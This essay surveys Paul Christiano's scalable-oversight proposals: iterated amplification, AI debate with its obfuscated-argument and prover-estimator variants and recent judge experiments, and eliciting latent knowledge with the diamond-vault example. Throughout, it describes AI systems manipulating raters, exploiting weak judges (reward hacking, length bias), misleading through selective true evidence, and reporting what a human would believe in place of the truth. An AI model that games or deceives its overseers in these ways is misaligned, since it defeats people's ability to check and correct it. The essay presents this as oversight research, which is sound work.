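# Paul Christiano's proposals for trusting AI outputs that people cannot fully understand

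## What problem did Christiano set out to solve, and how does iterated amplification work?

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that aims to keep human supervision reliable when an AI system is more capable than the person supervising it. The need arises from how developers train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure depends on people being able to tell a good output from a bad one.

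Some AI outputs are illegible, meaning that a competent person cannot check the answer, plan or proof by understanding it. A rater can only score how good such an output looks, so training rewards looking good. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) gave the example of an AI that maximises reported user satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. It might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Redwood Research's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes a milder version in present systems. It reports an impression, formed by working with the models and not measured, that their work seems to be improving faster in appearance than in substance, especially where checking is hard.

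Paul Christiano helped invent RLHF while he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and he now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. Between 2018 and 2021, he and his co-authors proposed iterated amplification, debate between two AIs before a weaker judge, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which aims to make a model report truthfully what it has worked out internally.

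Christiano's proposals began with a 2016 essay, which Morgan S (2026) revisited on its tenth anniversary in *Prosaic AI alignment*. In the 2016 essay, Christiano argued that developers might build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that nobody would know how to align it. He therefore looked for methods that would work with ordinary machine learning.

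### The amplification algorithm

Christiano and his co-authors sorted tasks by where the training signal comes from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. Neither source is enough for setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, because no single person can do the task or understand enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. Iterated amplification is meant to build a training signal for such tasks from judgments that people can make.

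The method involves a person, H, and a model, X. Given a hard question, H writes a subquestion and a copy of X answers it. H reads the answer, writes another subquestion, and after a fixed number of rounds answers the original question. This team of H and several copies of X is written Amplifyᴴ(X). X then learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to produce the team's answer in one step. H next works with copies of the improved X, and the cycle repeats.

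Training takes far more questions than a person could sit through. The researchers therefore add a second model, H′, which imitates H's part of the work: choosing subquestions and combining the answers. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with help from X, and the system stores a transcript of each one, with every subquestion, every subanswer and the final answer.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts, learning to predict what H would ask next and what H would conclude.
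3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions, again with help from X.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

H has to keep contributing throughout, because H′ must predict how H responds to X's subanswers, and those change as X improves.

At first X answers at random, but H can handle some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions, and X learns to copy those too. H with several copies of X is always a little better than one copy of X, so X still has something to learn from as it improves. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. If each question splits into two subquestions, ten levels of splitting give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, questions at the bottom.

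Training uses the tree of subquestions and then discards it, and the finished X may solve the problem in some other way. Christiano and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because solving an interesting problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But a user of the finished X has no chain of small steps to inspect and has to trust the process that produced X.

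### A permutation and a transit system

The simplest of the 2018 tasks concerns permutations. A permutation σ is a rule that rearranges a set of items, and σᵏ(x) is the place where item x ends up after k applications of the rule. H can look up a single application, σ(x), and always gets the correct answer. For higher powers H relies on two identities:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

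Suppose there are five items, and σ sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 back to 1. H can find σ²(1) with two lookups, from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5. X learns to answer questions about σ². To find σ⁴(1), H then asks X for σ²(1), which is 5, and for σ²(5), which is 4. Once X has learned σ⁴, H can find σ⁸(1) by asking for σ⁴(1), which is 4, and then σ⁴(4), which is 2. Applying σ eight times by hand, starting from 1, also gives 2.

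The experiment used up to 64 items and powers up to 63. H can compute σ⁶³ with two questions about σ³¹ and one lookup, so X needs only five stages of learning, each doubling its range. Mistakes accumulate from stage to stage. If X is right about σ³¹ 95% of the time and its errors are independent, both subanswers will be right only about 90% of the time. The training curves show a small version of this effect. The team was slightly less accurate on harder questions than X was on the subquestions one level down, and X was always slightly less accurate than the team it imitated.

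The same paper gives an example closer to amplification's intended use, in which someone has to choose between two designs for a public transit system. An AI could imitate human judgment, which may be far from optimal, or learn from the long-term results of past systems, which take ten years to arrive. Under amplification, H would ask copies of X to compare the designs' usefulness, compare their costs and look for risks. The question about usefulness splits into which riders each design serves badly, how much capacity it has on the main routes and how often it will break down. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city.

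Unlike the permutation task, the transit system has no mathematical identity guaranteeing that correct subanswers produce a correct answer. H has to weigh a longer wait for one group of riders against a saving for everyone else, and the comparison omits any particular risk that nobody asks about. Christiano and his co-authors hoped that X would learn these value judgments along with the skill. They also pointed out that the split need not be efficient, or even very good, because X can still learn if ten copies of it working together do 10% better than one. They argued that human organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of X would have no office politics to manage.

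### The 2018 experiment

The experiment covered five toy problems. "Calls" are the number of times the researchers consulted the decomposer, H, over the whole of training.

| Task | Question | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item land after k applications of a rule? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | 6,000 |
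| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one point from another in a network of one-way links? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained a model on the true answers by ordinary supervised learning, which took tens of millions of labelled examples. Amplification was at worst modestly slower to learn the tasks, and it needed about twice as much computation per question because the team of H′ and X had to produce each training answer first. This was good evidence that the loop can be stable, because X learned from a target that it was partly producing itself and never saw the correct answers to the full questions.

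In this experiment, H was a hand-written algorithm that split every question in a way the researchers knew to be correct. Christiano and colleagues said that the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

### Tests of decomposition

The research organisation Ought studied that question directly. Its *Factored Cognition* uses the title phrase to mean breaking a sophisticated reasoning task into many small, mostly independent ones. In an experiment by Ought (2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not seen the review each looked at one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step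 passed.

Across 49 claims and 2,722 judgments, accuracy was 0.55 when judges saw only the claim, 0.65 when they saw quotations, and 0.69 when they saw subclaims as well. These figures are on the high side because Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and under two other settings accuracy was 0.59 and 0.55. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought called the method brittle. Some of the failures came from splitting up the task. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations referred to "kids" and "brats". It was clear from the whole review that the reviewer meant immature adults, but this was hard to show in a quotation short enough for the format.

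An OpenAI team that Christiano managed with Jan Leike tried decomposition on a larger scale. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a novel, then to summarise the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Raters compared each summary only with the passage or summaries it was based on, so they could supervise the model without reading the book. Having people read whole books would have made each data point more than 50 times as expensive.

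On 40 popular books from 2020, just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a score that some human-written summaries also received, but the model's average was well below the human average. Errors at the lower levels carried upwards, and summaries of whole books scored much lower than the individual steps did. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the model mistook an invitation to dance, phrased as a request for a character's hand, for a marriage proposal. Only the wider chapter made the meaning clear, so a rater who saw just the passage would have had little reason to object. Wu and colleagues did not settle which kinds of task can be split without losing this sort of context.

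They did keep the tree of summaries, which a reader could use to trace a stated fact back to the original text. Other evidence also suggests that visible subquestions help with checking. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) found that splitting a question made a model's stated reasoning a more faithful account of how it reached its answer.

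In more recent work, the model usually does the splitting. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system that writes code to cut a long input into pieces and then calls itself on them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced the approach with two other models and found that one level of recursion helped a great deal on complex tasks, but a second level severely degraded performance. *DAR* (2026), which tests how well models apply written rules, found that GPT-5.1's accuracy on an airline task fell from 0.863 with direct prompting to 0.125 with recursion, but barely changed on a set of yes-or-no questions.

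These systems split a question when they are used. Amplification splits one level at a time and trains X on the result before going deeper, so the collapse at the second level does not carry over directly. A bad split would still give X bad answers to learn from, and the training signal might not reveal it. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) similarly argues that when agents share a single set of weights, rewarding them for solving subtasks does not show whether those were the right subtasks to create.

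Two studies from 2026 brought people back into the process. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks, pass the ones it was unsure about to people, and combine the answers. They tried this on 191 questions where the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on a fact-finding test, 25 on questions about long texts, and 18 on very hard exam questions. It did not rise on three tests of spotting deception. The researchers suspect that the subtasks covered the subject of a conversation but not whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively.

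The follow-up is more worrying for oversight. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, most of them directly relevant to supervising AI. With a repeated form of subtask delegation, overall human accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, as people agreed with the AI model more often when it was right. But they also corrected fewer of its mistakes, and their accuracy on the items it got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison was observational, and on one dataset the model had filled in 96% of the subtasks in advance, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers. In Christiano's design, H chooses the subquestions, at least to begin with. But the 2018 paper also predicted that a sophisticated X might take over that job, which would put H in much the same position as these raters.

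### Yudkowsky's critique and Christiano's reply

Amplification has to produce a system that is safe as well as one that gives good answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which draws on amplification, presents as a benefit that non-experts can supervise a complex task through many small choices without understanding the whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued in 2018 that this kind of supervision is where amplification fails.

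Yudkowsky's first objection was that a system made of safe parts need not be safe. He compared an amplified team to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written instructions to produce fluent Chinese replies. The man cannot use the room to express his own wishes, because he does not know what the replies mean. Yudkowsky also imagined a bureaucracy of well-meaning workers who each live for one day and pass messages to one another. Each can learn algebra in a day but not calculus. If the bureaucracy as a whole uses advanced calculus to design an AI, no worker can tell whether the design serves a good or bad purpose, so their good intentions cannot guide it.

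Christiano agreed that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole, and said his argument did not assume that they do. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because some specific process inside it optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing such a process, and repeat. He conceded that a team of aligned agents could still carry out harmful optimisation, and that amplification would then have failed. He thought the disagreement was mainly about how far thinking can be decomposed, and hoped to settle it by experiment on simple tasks.

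Yudkowsky's second objection was that training an AI to imitate a trustworthy person produces an imperfect copy, and can instil more than the behaviour the trainers wanted. He thought a perfect copy would be as trustworthy as the original, and considered this the most interesting part of the proposal. Checking that a program solves a Rubik's Cube is much easier than checking that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out hidden phone signals. Similarly, an imitator that people cannot tell from a person may still have any bad property that people cannot detect. Imitating a person closely would also require a very capable model, so the developers would need a powerful and untrusted AI before they could begin.

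Christiano accepted that perfect imitation was implausible and said he did not rely on it. He proposed two further safeguards. The first was an overseer, produced by amplification, that was smarter than the model it oversaw and had some access to that model's internal reasoning, so that it could recognise an action chosen for a hidden purpose. The second was a set of techniques for finding the situations in which a model would behave worst. He called both hard problems and said he would largely give up hope for the approach if either proved impossible.

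They also argued about how much computation the scheme would need. Yudkowsky had understood one version to require a million competing models that would check each other's honesty. Christiano replied that he had become pessimistic about that version, and that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the method, because less careful developers would get ahead. The toy experiment doubled the computation, which is well inside that limit, but it included none of the extra safeguards.

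Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme would not work unless it started with an aligned superintelligence, though he still recommended funding Christiano's research. Christiano thought the difficulties were real but that most of them would affect any other approach to alignment too. The later tests mainly examined decomposition, and their results depended heavily on the task. They provide much less evidence about whether safety survives repeated rounds of training, since Ought trained no model and Wu and colleagues never trained a single model to replace their tree of summaries. Christiano's first safeguard also remained to be built. It requires an overseer that can find information a model has but leaves out of its output, a problem he returned to in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

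## Can a debate between two AIs let a weaker judge find the truth?

In iterated amplification, the person has to think of useful subquestions. Debate gives that work to two AIs with opposing interests and leaves the person to judge between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018):

1. Both AIs see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
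2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information.

Only one AI can win each debate, and each is trained to win as often as it can. After training, a user can ask for an answer without running a debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the best strategy for both AIs is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

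The first example in "AI Safety via Debate" is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. The full case for an answer is a tree containing every point, every reply to it and every reply to those replies, but the debate follows a single path through the tree. The judge can rely on that path because each debater picks its strongest reply at every turn, so if the best objection to Bali fails, the weaker ones would have failed too. A win for Bob means little, however, if Alice overlooked a better objection. Go works in the same way, since an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score at the end of a game between two professionals.

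### What a perfect debate could decide

To study how hard a problem debate might solve, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge of this kind that reaches the right answer after polynomially many steps if both AIs argue optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single AI's solution, with no opponent to criticise it, can only solve problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

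Their example is counting primes. There are six primes between 0 and 15, but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. The lower half has four primes and the upper half has two, so at least one of her figures must be wrong. She claims four and three, and Bob challenges the upper half. Alice then has to divide her three between 8–11 and 12–15, which each contain one prime. She claims one and two, and Bob challenges 12–15. She claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob challenges 14–15. Alice is left claiming that 14 or 15 is prime. She picks 15, and the judge finds that it is 3 × 5.

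Four halvings were enough for 16 numbers, and 100 would be enough for 2¹⁰⁰. The judge only has to add counts and test one number, but Bob has to know the true count in every range that Alice divides. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy, not as a forecast of what trained models would do.

The PSPACE theorem also assumes that the debaters already know how to play. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that a winning strategy can exist without any training process finding it. In their model, the debaters do not know how the judge decides and have to learn from the verdicts. They construct cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. On some problems, the best learner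 makes d mistakes with a perfect judge but on the order of d × k if the judge errs in k rounds. These are worst cases, and ordinary debates may be easier to learn from. Still, the theorem alone gives no reason to expect a model trained by debate to be honest.

The 2018 paper included one small experiment, on images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge, a neural network, saw only the pixels they took turns revealing. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the honest debater won only if it could beat all nine possible false digits. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% with six random pixels to 88.9% with six revealed by the debaters, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

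In those games the liar had to name a false digit at the start. When the liar could wait to see which wrong digit the pixels might support, the figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. The debaters could not misreport a pixel, and they chose their moves by searching through thousands of continuations with full access to the judge, so the test did not involve language or learning.

### Obfuscated arguments

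Debates about physics problems, with human debaters and human judges, exposed a more serious weakness, as Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020). They found ways to block several dishonest tactics, such as using an ambiguous phrase and settling on its meaning only later. To prevent this with AI debaters, they proposed saving a copy of the model when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy about what it meant.

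They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps, one of which is false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but has to guess which step to challenge, and finds the false one 1% of the time. In the other 99% of debates, the judge examines a true step and the dishonest debater wins. A sound argument of 100 steps looks almost the same to the judge, because every step the judge examines holds up. A judge could refuse to trust any long argument, but would then reject the sound ones as well.

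Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime. To argue that it is prime, the liar picks some value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that at least one of these claims is false, but neither debater can tell which, because working out where a factor lies is too hard. A judge might find this argument suspicious, but the similar arguments that came up in physics did not look suspicious, and Barnes and Christiano gave a general recipe for building them. The liar picks a subclaim that supports the answer and has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, then argues for that subclaim in the same way, and so on.

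They concluded that the earlier hope of checking arguments of almost any size had been "overly optimistic". A judge can trust an argument if it is small enough to check, or if it would take many errors to overturn it. If the conclusion could be wrong only when at least 20 of the 100 steps were false, ten random checks would find a false step in a wrong argument about 89% of the time. Amplification has the same difficulty, because a person cannot easily tell a good set of subquestions from one that includes a question the model cannot answer.

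### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At each stage, Bob's new probabilities are compared with his previous one, and in the last round a human judges the remaining claim directly. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she got it wrong.

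In the example with one false step in 100, Bob can give every step a 99% chance of being true. Alice does not know where the flaw is either, so the step she picks is almost certainly true, Bob's estimate is off by one percentage point, and she gains almost nothing from the obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this result: for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average gain close to zero using computing power not too far above hers. The computing power he needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each split. It includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10, so a long argument has to be broken down through many small splits.

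An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the question is whether most did. The majority would be lost only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies were unsound, so ρ = 4. For a chain of 100 steps that all have to hold, ρ = 100. To be safe, the protocol rejects true arguments that are not stable enough.

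The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and became co-authors on the July 2026 version.

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the work in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that it did not solve her original examples. She had always thought the difficulty was recognising good arguments that happen to be fragile, and she read the stability condition as excluding any proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition allows such a proof, but ρ then equals the number of subclaims, so the debate loses its advantage over checking everything. Irving agreed with her broader assessment and added that Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows, so a much stronger Alice could still hide things from him.

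In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train models with the protocol, using questions about long passages. The debaters either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the strategies models learn in training, a concern Lechner and colleagues share. But the result is weak evidence about larger models, because the debaters started from a model with only about a billion parameters, which sometimes failed to produce a valid probability in test runs before any training.

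*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer, simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can then pick a subclaim to debate further, or show that the split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. If Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, one bad paper would overturn the majority, so Bob can object. If she says that two-thirds support her when a majority does not, she must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she counts as favourable, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by picking one of them at random.

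Over three levels of such splits, his chance of catching Alice is at least 1 in 64, so in about 190 repetitions he would catch her at least once 95% of the time. With 99 papers at each split, checking every branch would take 970,299 judgments.

The protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each individual question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which would make it harder to learn. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better on these problems if it uses the human judge only as a source of verdicts. Handling fragile arguments will therefore require a further assumption about how people judge.

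### Experiments with human and AI judges

All these theorems assume a reliable judge at the last step. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how well real judges do in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

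Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. It did not rise in consultancy, a comparison condition in which a single AI argued for one of the statements and the judge could ask it questions (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several people's answers, weighted by how confident each was, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further. Debate clearly helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and training an AI on these verdicts would reward many wrong answers.

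The results for AI judges were less uniform than the paper's title suggests. These are the figures for six judges that received no instructions about what to believe:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

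Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer many of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the people did. Carro and colleagues also ran a version closer to the human experiment, instructing half the AI judges to hold a false belief. In that version, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve.

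In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate helps a weak AI judge tell a stronger model's right answers from its wrong ones. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect answers. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

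In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. The other two judges tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed under consultancy, but in only 16–31% with a critic. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added mathematics problems and described the condition for success as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

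Both teams found that the benefit varies by model and that the smallest judges gain nothing, but their results differ for some of the stronger judges. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, Elasky and colleagues measured a gain of 14 points over consultancy, while Carro and colleagues found a rise of 3 points that could have been chance. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. A judge can test a proposed rule against the examples in a logic puzzle, but needs outside sources to check a claim about the history of supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues also made one debater always defend a false statement, whereas the critic in the other study was free to agree. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs of models, so the conditions they propose are still a hypothesis.

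Neither study used the verdicts to train a model, which is the purpose of debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, did this with mathematics problems and a weaker AI judge that never saw the correct answers. When a single model trained against this judge, it soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rose while its answers got worse. Adding a critic largely prevented the decline. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

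The team had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless the rules restrain them. They also found that an extra round of debate could make up for a weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from rebuttals, but they measured single verdicts, not the effects of training.

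These experiments give little information about obfuscated arguments. Irving said in 2025 that follow-up studies had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and the 2026 experiments used short exchanges and were not designed to provoke it.

### A correct verdict with selective evidence

Even a debate that ends in the right verdict may mislead the judge about related matters. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often win in several honest ways. It can choose which true statements to make, how to frame them and in what order. Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and it does. The winning debater could cite only trials of one company's version, and the judge might conclude that the other versions are worse, even though nobody said so.

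Holland and colleagues proved that, in one existing debate protocol, a debater can reveal information unrelated to the question and still win. One debater reports a probability at each step of a computation, and the other can challenge any figure that is too far from the truth. A debater can shade its figures slightly upwards if some unrelated fact is true and slightly downwards if it is false, while staying within the tolerance. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

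The proof measures how much information about the unrelated fact the transcript contains, not whether a human judge would notice it or be misled. As a partial remedy, the researchers let the opposing debater look for small deviations that persist over many rounds. This gives the judge more work and does not stop a debater from choosing which true studies to cite.

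## What if the AI knows something that no explanation brings out?

Amplification and debate give a person subanswers or arguments to judge, so they help only with what the AIs put into words. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) concerns facts that a model uses but does not state. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem.

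### The vault

Their example is a vault that guards a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner cannot operate it, so an AI does. The main part of this AI is a predictor, a model that takes the camera feed so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for actions that lead to a highly rated video.

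Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it while the camera shows a recording of the diamond on its pedestal. The video looks the same in both cases, so people rate them equally. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but the search might find a plan that fools all of them. Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on an arms race between people and their own AI.

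To predict the feed correctly after the theft, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. In that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge, but they looked for a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks a fact and improves the model's predictions by doing so. If the owner could get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still there?", they could reject the plan without understanding how the thief had tampered with the camera.

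A component called the reporter answers such questions in ordinary language by reading the predictor's internal computation. The obvious way to train it is on cases that people can label confidently, such as videos in which a weak AI runs the vault and its attempts at tampering are easy to spot. The hope is that the reporter will then also answer honestly in hard cases.

### Two reporters with the same score

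This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the point that contains the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

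Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief covers the camera clumsily and takes it | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tampers with the camera undetectably and takes it | No | Yes | No |

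People can reliably label only the first three kinds of case for training, and the two reporters agree on those. More examples would not separate them, because people can label a case correctly only when their beliefs about it are true. Mistakes in the labels would lead training to favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. If people mislabel one video in 100, the human simulator can match all 100 labels, while the direct translator matches 99.

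### Penalising complicated or slow reporters

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game with two roles. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The situation can be unlikely, but it must be consistent and possible to describe in detail. The reporter must also give a plainly wrong answer to a simple question when the predictor knows the right one. If the breaker finds one such counterexample, the builder has to start over.

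In most of their cases, both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on those of others. One variable might be the diamond's location and another the voltage on a wire.

The builder could add a penalty for complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world, whereas a direct translator only needs rules for converting the predictor's variables into human concepts. Suppose the simulator takes H bits to describe and the translator takes T(n) bits for a predictor with n variables. The penalty favours the honest translator as long as T(n) is less than H. But H stays fixed because it depends only on the human model, while T(n) can keep growing as the predictor gets larger and more alien, so for a large enough predictor the penalty would favour the simulator.

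A penalty on computing time runs into a similar problem. With 10¹³ variables, the translator might have to consult a great many of them to answer even a simple question. It can reuse the results of hard reasoning the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to reason through the human model afresh. The breaker replies that the training questions may not require much reasoning. An encrypted message would slow the simulator down, but if the predictor cannot decrypt it either, the translator gains no advantage. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less conclusive than the others, and left open whether a well-chosen dataset could make the honest translator faster than the simulator.

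They also considered penalising a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation to answer. The predictor usually works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show, so an honest reporter could answer sooner. But a thief might first make the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, and then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft is still undecided. A reporter under pressure to answer early would say that the diamond is safe.

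### When AI helpers are not enough

Another approach is to improve the labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the video truthfully. If the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, the operator knows which one the plan exploited, while a viewer may check the wrong ones. A reporter that copied an ordinary viewer would get some labels wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a very thorough viewer, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter would match the operator's labels but miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

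The builder can then use AI helpers trained by amplification or debate. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these methods work, so the helpers do scientific research and describe the results as honestly as they can. With this help, the operator can learn new physics, and can plan and correctly label attacks that no unaided person would understand.

The breaker's objection is about how much computation is needed. The predictor acquired its knowledge by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which makes many small adjustments to a network to reduce its errors. Helpers have to extend human knowledge through steps that people can follow. There is no obvious reason why both routes should take the same amount of computation to reach the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues compared a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins,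 with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might take much more computation to train.

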